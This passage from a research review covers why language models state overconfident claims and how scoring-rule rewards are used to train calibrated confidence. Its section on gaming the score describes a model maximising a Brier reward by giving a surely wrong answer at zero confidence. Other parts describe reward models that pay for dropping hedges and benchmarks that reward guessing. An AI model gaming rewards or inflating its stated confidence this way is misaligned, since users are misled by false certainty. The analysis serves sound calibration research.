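They also varied how long Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason before answering. Accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, rose to 45.0% with a little, and fell to 35.7% with more, while the model became more overconfident. With 300 statements, the initial rise of about three points could easily be chance, though the later fall was larger. A second set covered 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Reasoning lowered accuracy on this set too, from 66.9% to 62.4%.

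### A test of GPT-5.2's wording

*Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, a leading commercial model at the time, in December 2025. The researchers took 59 statements from European guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps, wrote a short patient case for each, and asked the model what to do. Three specialists then judged whether its advice agreed with the guideline and whether its wording suited the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence.

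The advice agreed with the guideline in 54 cases. The wording was suitable for 37 of the 41 statements based on high or moderate quality evidence (90%), but for only 8 of the 18 based on low quality evidence (44%). The researchers then repeated the questions with an instruction to consider both ratings and adjust the wording to match. The share of answers with suitable wording rose from 75% to 95%.

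That improvement is encouraging because it took only a sentence in the prompt. The model may already have had rough information about how good the evidence was, but not used it until prompted. However, it may simply have hedged more, which would have looked like improvement because the specialists, who knew the ratings, were looking mainly for wording that was too firm. The guidelines also print both ratings beside each statement, so the model could have memorized them. The specialists gave one combined judgement, and they counted a firm "should" as a mistake for any weak recommendation, even one based on good evidence.

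Repeating the test with guidelines published after the model's training would rule out the possibility that the model had memorized the ratings. The specialists would also need to penalize unnecessary hedging on well-supported statements and judge the answers without knowing which prompt produced them.

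## Finding out where a model's stated confidence comes from

When a model states a weakly supported claim too firmly, its internal confidence may be too high, its wording may overstate that confidence, or both. Most evidence about the causes comes from small experiments on openly available models, because researchers need access to the training text, the reward system or the internal activations.

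### Proportions in the training text

Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each continuation appears. Suppose 100 comparable passages reach a point where the writer says either that a food lowers cholesterol or that it doesn't, and 90 of them say that it does. If the model gives "does" a probability of *q*, its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

−(0.9 ln *q* + 0.1 ln(1 − *q*)).

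The average loss is lowest at *q* = 0.9, where it is 0.33, compared with 0.55 at *q* = 0.6 and 0.47 at *q* = 0.99. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.9, whether the 90 passages describe 22 trials or are all copied from one article about ten volunteers. A model that assigned 0.6 would have a higher loss, even if a careful reader of the studies would give the same figure.

The proportion also depends on who chooses to write about a claim. Hardly anyone publishes an article to say that a single serving of Brazil nuts does not lower cholesterol, so nearly every passage on the subject may say that it does. An obscure claim that nobody has tried to refute can have a higher proportion of passages supporting it than a disputed claim with much stronger evidence.

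This argument treats all 100 passages as alike, but a model also learns from the surrounding text. Suppose 80 of the passages come from magazines and all assert the claim, while the other 20 come from medical reviews and are split evenly between asserting and denying it. The best-fitting probability is still 0.9 overall, but it is 1.0 after text that reads like a magazine and 0.5 after text that reads like a review. A large model could learn both probabilities, and the confidence of its answer would then depend partly on which kind of text the conversation resembled.

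Real models also fit the proportions only roughly, and they learn rare facts badly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents relevant to each trivia question they tested. One large model's accuracy was about 25% on questions with ten relevant documents and above 55% on questions with ten thousand. When they retrained a smaller model without some of the documents, its accuracy on the matching questions fell, so the relationship is at least partly causal. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, using the popularity of Wikipedia pages to estimate how often their subjects appear in training data.

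Later work has made the link more precise. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that when facts have no pattern, as with birthdays, the share a well-calibrated pretrained model gets wrong by inventing answers should be at least about the share that appear only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More recently, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to measure exposure directly by searching OLMo 2's training text.

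These studies test whether models recall true facts. Frequency is a helpful guide for such facts, so it is sensible for a model to be less sure of rare ones. The studies do not test whether repeating a false or weak claim many times in the training data makes a model surer of it, although the loss function gives good reason to expect this.

### Learning which sources to believe

Training text often contradicts itself, and a model may not give every passage equal weight. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birth dates. Five short texts in one style stated the first set, and five in another style stated the second. They trained LLaMA2-7B on all of these texts and then checked which set the model assigned a higher probability.

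The models favored the newspaper version over the novel-style version for 63.9% of the facts, and over the social media version for 60.7%. They favored correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones 59.5% of the time, and favored newspapers and scientific reports about equally. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal texts because these usually agree with the rest of the training text. To test this, they attributed conflicting claims about people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of these people, they added neutral texts that agreed with one group more often than the other. They then tested the model on people for whom it had seen only the two conflicting reports. The more often a group had agreed with the neutral texts, the more the model favoured it. The model's original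 preference for newspaper style over novel style disappeared when neutral texts supported both equally often, and reversed when nine in ten supported the novel style.

GPT-3 behaved in a similar way in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023). The training text described 60 fictional chatbots, and two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, disagreed about what each one did. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included descriptions with no named source, each matching one of the two outlets. When these descriptions always matched TechNews, GPT-3 repeated TechNews's version for 98% of the remaining 20 chatbots. When they matched TechNews 75% of the time, GPT-3 still repeated its version for 92%. These percentages don't measure how sure GPT-3 was of each answer.

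A model can also learn to absorb more from one source than from another. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) used random strings of letters as labels for two sources. Statements from both sources linked invented aliases to famous people. The first source's statements agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while the second's contradicted them.

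The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without any questions that could reveal which were right. When they later asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on the statements with the first label. The difference was small and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. On a more direct test, the model did better with statements carrying a label it had never seen than with those carrying the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained.

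These three experiments are encouraging because they show that models can learn more from some passages than from others. But in all of them, a source is "reliable" if it agrees with other training text. By that standard, a magazine that repeats what every other magazine prints is more reliable than a careful review that contradicts them. A developer could perhaps use models' ability to learn selectively by adding text in which well-designed studies agree with later findings more often than weak studies do.

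### Repetition in people and in models

Merely hearing a statement again makes people more inclined to believe it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate plausible statements on a seven-point scale in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of new statements hardly changed. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) showed that the effect can occur even when people know better. Repetition made the statement that a sari is a short pleated skirt worn by Scots more believable to people who knew the word "kilt".

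*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) looked for a similar effect in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, building or organization. The tables disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Because the subjects were fictional, the model could not rely on what it had learned in training. The researchers first measured the probability of each answer with no sources named, then credited the tables to invented sources and measured the change. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders.

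All 13 models favoured a version with a named source over one marked as having no source. Across the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, while academic titles made little difference.

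The models also answered too readily. In one test, Schuster and colleagues gave no sources and added the option "Can't be answered". The two tables were equally plausible, so this was the only sensible choice. Just one model gave it more than half of the probability, and nine gave it 20% or less.

Repetition was enough to reverse the ranking of sources. The researchers set a government agency, the most favoured source, against social media users, the least favoured, and presented the social media version in three ways.

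| Presentation of the social media version | Additional evidence | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|---|
| One table, credited to two users | A second user | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, credited to different users | A second user | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both credited to the same user | None | 30.0 points |

The models generally stayed with the government when they saw one table, but all of them switched to social media when they saw two. The first two rows contain the same evidence, two users against one agency, so the difference of about 28 points comes from printing the table twice. In the last row, the second table adds no evidence, yet it has nearly as much effect as a second witness. The models were responding mostly to the number of copies, which matters much less than the number of independent sources.

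Prompting the models to judge the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. A frozen copy, the teacher, received each pair of tables once. The copy in training, the student, sometimes received one table twice and learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave without the duplicate. A second part of the training kept the student close to the teacher when neither table was repeated.

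The model was trained with newspapers and individuals as sources and tested with governments and social media users. It was also prompted to consider credibility. When the other version had no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. Without repetition, the model's preference for the government version fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, about 72.5% of its original size. When the other version came from social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government version rose slightly.

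This is a good result for a small amount of training, but it comes from one model choosing between two answers, and the copies were identical. Magazines that copy one another usually change the wording, so a model would have to detect that several different articles describe the same ten volunteers. It would also need to give some weight to a second report that is independent. The experiment tested repetition only within a prompt. Repetition across billions of training documents affects a model by changing its parameters, and the same fix may not work there.

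### Copying the sound of confidence

A model may also state "95%" because that number tends to follow a request for a probability, whatever the question. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* introduced TracVC, a method that looks for signs of this. Given a question, the model's answer and its stated confidence, TracVC retrieves two sets of ten training documents. Documents in the first set share words with the question and answer, while those in the second share words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave.

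TracVC then estimates how much each document influenced the stated confidence by comparing gradients, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to make a piece of text more probable. A training document gets a high influence score if its gradient is similar to that of the model's response. For every question, the method compares the score of each document about the content with the score of each document about confidence. The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of comparisons in which the content document scores higher, divided by the number in which the confidence document does.

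| Model | Content-over-confidence ratio | Share of comparisons won by content |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% |

For OLMo2-13B, documents that were merely about confidence had the greater influence on the model's stated confidence more often than documents on the subject of the question. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but they tested only one model of that size, so this is little more than a guess. Further stages of post-training raised the ratio in some models and lowered it in others.

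The method has serious limits. It finds documents by matching words, so it can miss a relevant passage that uses different terms, and it looks at only twenty documents per question from a vast collection. It is also correlational, because nobody removed the documents and retrained the model to see whether its confidence changed. When the researchers left the stated confidence out of the calculation, the ratio for OLMo2-13B fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the ratio does little to explain why the model stated 95% and not 60%.

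Even a high ratio would not show that a model's confidence follows the evidence. If dozens of magazine articles about Brazil nuts raised the model's confidence, TracVC would count that as influence from content.

### Training on people's preferences

In post-training, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, and then train the assistant to produce answers with high predicted scores. If people dislike hedging, the assistant learns to hedge less.

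Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families at different stages. Before RLHF, the models used more hedges such as "maybe" than emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". After RLHF, they used more emphatic phrases than hedges. The researchers also had a publicly available reward model score questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

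The raters' own choices showed a much weaker tendency. In the datasets behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, so raters chose about 47% of the texts that contained a hedge, when an even split would be 50%. They also slightly disfavoured emphatic phrases, so they seem to have preferred plain statements to strong ones.

Raters may have had a good reason for rejecting hedged texts. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine assistants to express their certainty, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. So a rater who chose the better answer would tend to reject hedged ones, even if she had nothing against hedging. But the reward model penalized hedged openings before any answer had appeared. An assistant trained with it could raise its score by dropping the hedge without improving the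 answer.

Numerical confidence has a similar problem. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers that people had compared and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in that score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer.

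Leng and colleagues' results are mixed, although they conclude that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse. With Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. One reason is that RLHF also made many of the answers more accurate, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays high. With Mistral-7B answering directly, the error rose on five of six question sets, but always by less than 0.02. As described earlier, Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved stated confidence.

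The clearest evidence comes from a variation in which the researchers asked for confidence scores during RLHF, so that the reward model could influence them directly. After training with the ordinary reward model, Llama3-8B almost stopped giving higher confidence to correct direct answers than to wrong ones. The AUROC for these answers was between 0.50 and 0.53 on all six question sets, whereas it had been as high as 0.61 before RLHF.

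They then retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on the answers people had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected, and repeated the process with the same prompts. On CommonsenseQA, which consists of everyday multiple-choice questions, the calibration error fell from 0.222 to 0.121 and the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.56. Since only the reward model had changed, this is good evidence that the original one had helped make the stated confidence unreliable. But an AUROC of 0.56 is still poor discrimination, and slightly below the model's 0.59 before RLHF. Most of the gain came from the model stating lower confidence in general.

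### What researchers have found inside models

Two studies from 2026 looked for the parts of a model that produce overconfident statements. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, some with enough evidence to determine the answer and some without. In one example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil must be in the blue one, but if it rules out only the white box, the pencil might be in the blue one.

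The model handled nearly all of the first kind correctly. On the second kind, it was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it answered in a sentence, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The last figure may be too high, because a model could give a 5 to mean it was sure the answer was unknown.

The researchers then searched the model's middle layers for features, recurring patterns of activity that a separate program had learned to pick out. They found 20 features that strongly pushed the model towards words such as "might". When they suppressed these features, all the answers that had been correctly uncertain became certain. Suppressing the top 20 features linked to certainty changed nothing. This model therefore seems to express certainty by default and to hedge only when a small set of features is active enough.

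Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of the 34 wrongly certain sentences and 30 of the 82 cases where the model should have said "I don't know". It corrected only 1 of the 241 overconfident ratings. A developer who fixes a model's wording may therefore leave its confidence ratings almost unchanged.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied confidence stated as a number. They asked two models with 3 billion parameters factual questions, then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 99 for each answer. When a model had confidently given a wrong answer, they replaced that answer with the right one and left everything else the same. Oddly, this sometimes lowered the model's confidence. They used those cases to trace which components of the model had been raising the score.

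The components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and at least eight of the top ten were the same across different sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, under 1% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' tendency towards high scores. These components also responded similarly to right and wrong answers. By contrast, the parts involved in recalling facts extended through earlier layers. A model may therefore hold useful information about a fact without that information having much effect on the number it states, which would fit the gap between probes and stated grades.

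Zhao and colleagues next reduced the activity of the top ten components while the model stated its confidence, on all questions, including those it had answered correctly. On PopQA, a question set built by Mallen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.020. The improvement was smaller on multiple-choice exam questions, where the same model's error fell by about 57% at best.

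The strongest result looks worse when measured by Brier score. A milder intervention had the best Brier score, 0.146, with a calibration error of 0.063. A stronger intervention reduced the calibration error to 0.020 but raised the Brier score to 0.161. It apparently made the confidence scores more alike, so they matched the average accuracy better but were less informative about individual answers.

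Both studies examined small models only after post-training, so they cannot show whether the bias towards certainty came from the firm tone of the training text or from people's preferences. Researchers could find out by repeating the work on OLMo, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. If the same components already raise confidence after pretraining, a better reward model would have to counteract them as well as stop rewarding high confidence scores.

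## Training confidence with scoring rules

Reward models that favour high confidence encourage overconfidence. So does training and comparing models on tests that count right answers, because such tests reward guessing. Scoring a model's stated confidence along with its answer can remove that incentive, but only if developers choose the formula carefully.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

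Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance *p* of being right expects *p* points from guessing and none from abstaining, so guessing is always the better choice. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday is worth 1/365 of a point. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues compare two models that differ only in that one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses. The guessing model scores higher, though its users read more false statements.

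Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that only one of ten influential evaluations gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

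Some school exams discourage guessing by subtracting *L* points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a blank earns zero, an answer with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is one point, above 75% when it is three, and above 90% when it is nine. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust its caution to match.

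They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated the equivalent of a one-point penalty, the method raised all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at the three-point and nine-point penalties. They would have scored higher by never answering, so they were overconfident about when to answer.

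A penalty of this kind only teaches a model whether to answer. To teach it to distinguish 40% confidence from 85%, developers need a score that depends on the confidence it states.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being correct is *p*, the average cost is

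*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The model's choice of *q* affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. If the true chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating either 0.5 or 0.9, so the rule penalizes too little confidence as much as too much.

Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a developer set the penalty to the absolute difference between *q* and the outcome, without squaring it. If the true chance is again 0.7, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7, 0.34 for 0.9, and 0.30 for 1.0, so a model trained on this rule would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

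The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives a penalty of −ln *q* when the answer is correct and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong, so it punishes confident errors heavily. A wrong answer at 99% confidence gets a penalty of 4.6, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score. At 100% the penalty is infinite, so developers have to limit confidence to a range that stops just short of 0 and 1.

An answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so its "true chance" of being right means the share of correct answers among all the cases that the model cannot distinguish from this one. If a model gets 30% of obscure dates right and cannot distinguish one such date from another, its best policy is to state 30% confidence for each.

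### How a model can game the score

When training affects a model's answers as well as its confidence, the Brier score alone can favor a useless answer over one that is probably right. If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and it states 70% confidence, its average penalty is 0.21. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong, such as "a banana" for the capital of Australia, and states 0% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and its penalty is zero.

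*SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method with this loophole. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of about 90,000 questions and grouped the answers by meaning. They based the target confidence on the size of the group containing the right answer, and had GPT-4 explain why the samples disagreed. They trained a model to imitate this material, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − 2(*outcome* − *q*)². Under this reward, an answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, earns 0.58 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 1. Xu and colleagues report that their models stayed about as accurate as before, but the training was short, so the models may not have learned to exploit the loophole.

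*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closed this loophole by adding one point for a correct answer. The reward is *outcome* − (*q* − *outcome*)², where *outcome* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, a model that states its confidence honestly earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. That is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0 for one that is surely wrong. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

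The size of the bonus relative to the penalty affects whether a model gains by attempting an answer. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt under four formulas. Under all four, a model can earn 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, so it gains by giving up in this way wherever the table shows a negative number.

| Reward | Best answer has a 70% chance | Best answer has a 40% chance |
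|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| One point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| One point, minus twice the Brier penalty | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| One point, minus the logarithmic penalty | 0.09 | −0.27 |

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards are safe in general. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a correct answer at confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. As confidence rises, *f* should rise and *g* should fall. The average reward should be highest when the model states its confidence honestly, and it should be higher when the model's best answer is more likely to be right.

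Stating the true chance *p* gives the highest average reward only if a small increase in confidence above *p* brings no net gain, which requires *p* *f*′(*p*) = −(1 − *p*) *g*′(*p*). At 70%, for example, raising the confidence slightly must gain 3/7 as much when the answer is right as it loses when the answer is wrong. When this condition holds, the slope of the best average reward is *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at the same confidence. Effort to answer correctly therefore raises the average reward as long as this gap is positive. The gap is smallest at zero confidence, so a developer only has to check that *f*(0) is at least *g*(0).

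The Brier penalty alone fails this check, because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Adding a one-point bonus for right answers makes the two equal, which is just enough to pass, but doubling the penalty makes the reward fail again. With the logarithmic score, no fixed bonus is enough, because the penalty for a right answer at zero confidence is infinite. A large enough bonus does work if stated confidence is kept a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

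Tan and colleagues also show how these rewards relate to exam penalties. Suppose a model states its confidence and an examiner then draws a threshold at random. If the confidence is above the threshold, the examiner grades the answer, using the penalty for errors that suits that threshold. Otherwise the model scores zero. When low thresholds are more likely than high ones in the right proportion, the average score equals the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training on this reward therefore in effect trains the model for every possible penalty at once.

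Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on four sets of questions. With only the Brier or logarithmic score as the reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four. On a set of reading questions from which the researchers had removed some of the source passages, a model trained only for correctness got 63% of the easy questions and 21% of the hard ones right. Adding a Brier penalty barely changed these figures, to 63% and 20%, but doubling the penalty lowered them to 53% and 10%, a proportionally larger drop on the hard questions.

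Some of the models that gave up answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. That is better for a user than a false answer, but under the doubled penalty a model scores higher by giving up even when it has a 45% chance of being right. Models do not always learn to do this, and on one set of mathematics problems the doubled penalty did no noticeable harm. Even a reward that met all the conditions, however, cut accuracy on the easier problems in a harder mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

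### Two methods and their results

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer usually depends on facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt contained eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed one of the relevant paragraphs from a third of the prompts and both from another third. The model reasoned about the question, answered it, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty, and then stated its confidence.

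| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness got the same figures as one that stated 100% every time. RLCR was almost as accurate and far better calibrated. Most of the improvement in Brier score came from lowering confidence overall, since a model with RLCR's accuracy that stated 62% for every answer would have scored about 0.24. But RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 shows that its stated confidence also partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

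The reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, RLCR's error rose only to 0.09, while asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the loophole differently. The model first answers the question, and training then treats that answer as fixed and changes only how the model states its confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10. Because the reward never affects the choice of answer, a deliberately wrong answer brings no advantage, so the method can use a capped logarithmic score without a bonus for correctness.

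After Llama-3-8B was trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Before training, it had mostly chosen confidence levels of 8 or above. A probe trained on the model's activations did nearly as well, with the same calibration error and an AUROC of 0.82. The activations apparently already contained much of the information needed, and training taught the model to state it. Because the training keeps the model's answers fixed, it cannot also make the model more accurate.

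### How far the training carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every question users will ask, so its performance on new kinds of questions matters more than these results. Lee and Lee (2026) evaluated RLCR independently in *RL-ARC*. They trained three models on mathematics and tested them on other reasoning tasks and factual questions. The table compares their results with those of the original studies. In each pair of figures, the first is from before training and the second from after.

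| Study and model | Training questions | New questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | Six sets | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Five sets | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Six sets | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | Mathematics | Six sets | 0.44 → 0.28 | 0.61 → 0.64 |
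| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Six sets | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.65 → 0.66 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Trivia | Medical exam | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Trivia | Everyday reasoning | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

Calibration error usually fell by a third or more, but it stayed near 0.2 or above in all but one case. In Lee and Lee's tests, the models barely improved at discrimination, which means telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their Qwen2.5-7B model mainly learned to be less confident. After RLCR, its Brier score on the new questions was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving its overall accuracy, 46%, as its confidence every time.

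Lee and Lee also found a larger loss of accuracy than Damani and colleagues did. On mathematics, Llama-8B got 52% right after RLCR, compared with 59% after training for correctness alone. Their method, RL-ARC, also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning and penalizes high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. RL-ARC recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, and calibration error on new questions fell from 0.28 to 0.19.

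Wang and colleagues attribute the poor discrimination to the model rarely trying different confidence levels during training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the rewards its responses earn, so a model that states 95% confidence in 98 of every 100 attempts will seldom learn that 30% would have earned more. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

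They therefore added a stage before reinforcement learning, called CalibSFT, to get the model used to stating the whole range of confidence values. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and either 100% if the response is right or 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 40%, so the right responses get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The average target is still 40%. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value, and the model imitates the reasoning only in the correct ones. CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested.

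Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The training minimized the squared error of the prediction, a loss much like the Brier score. On topics left out of training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. Part of the difference may come from the format, because the trained models gave their predictions through a probe and not in words.

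Yax and colleagues then compared these predictions with each model's consistency, or how concentrated its probability was on a few of the options. For one model tested on unfamiliar medical topics, the predictions correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were much too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test problems were closer to the training problems, the predictions correlated 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

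Consistent answers are usually accurate on subjects a model has learned well, which is probably why models learn early in training to base their confidence on consistency. This fails for popular errors. If a false claim appears hundreds of times in a model's training data, the model will tend to repeat it every time, and training with a scoring rule would then make it confident in the claim.

### When the answer key is wrong

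In all these methods, "correct" means that an answer matches a stored answer key. A program does the matching, and it can make mistakes even when the key is good. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accept an answer to a trivia question if enough of its words overlap with the key, so "George W. Bush" would pass when the right answer is "George H. W. Bush". Tan and colleagues warn that such errors may affect a model's confidence. Rare, random errors do limited harm. For example, a program that rejected 5% of right answers at random would teach the model to state about 67% where it should state 70%.

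Systematic errors in the answer key do more harm. Suppose a developer adds health questions with answers taken from popular articles, so the key marks the Brazil nut claim as true. When the model affirms the claim with confidence *q*, the Brier penalty is (1 − *q*)², which falls as *q* rises to 1. The study had ten volunteers, but its size doesn't affect the penalty. Stating 60% incurs a penalty of 0.16 each time the question comes up, even if 60% reflects the evidence well.

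The same thing happens with a whole class of claims. Suppose there are 100 popular health claims with weak support, of which 50 are true, but the answer key marks 90 as true. The model affirms all 100 and cannot tell the true ones from the false ones.

| Stated confidence | Average Brier cost with the flawed key | Average Brier cost with a correct key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.41 |

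Training with the flawed key teaches the model to state 90%. If the developer then tests the model with a key from the same source, the measured calibration error will be zero, although the model is overconfident by 40 percentage points. If the key's writers instead mark every unproven claim as false, training will push the model towards denying those claims with near certainty, which the evidence doesn't support either.

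None of these studies trained one model with a correct answer key and another with a key that marks popular but weakly supported claims as true, then compared their confidence in similar claims left out of training. The mathematics shows the direction of the effect for claims in the training set, but how far it would spread to other claims is unknown.

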